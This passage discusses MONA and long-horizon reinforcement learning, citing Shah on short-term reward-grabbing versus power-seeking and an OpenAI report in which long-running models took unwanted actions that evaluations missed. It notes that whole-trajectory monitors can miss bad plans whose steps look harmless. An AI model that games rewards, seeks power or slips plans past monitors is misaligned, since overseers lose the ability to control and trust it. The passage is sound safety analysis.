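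Leading developers have meanwhile moved towards longer horizons. In June 2026, Shah said that reinforcement learning was running over a week at most. He expected this to teach models to grab short-term reward rather than to form the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. But a week of work can contain thousands of the steps that MONA would rate separately.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that limited internal use revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it in a limited form after adding new evaluations and monitoring of the model's whole course of action. Such monitoring can catch a bad plan whose individual steps look harmless, but only if the monitor recognises the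 plan as bad. MONA is meant to prevent bad plans that no monitor would recognise, but developers who adopted it would also have to give up good plans that overseers could not recognise as good.
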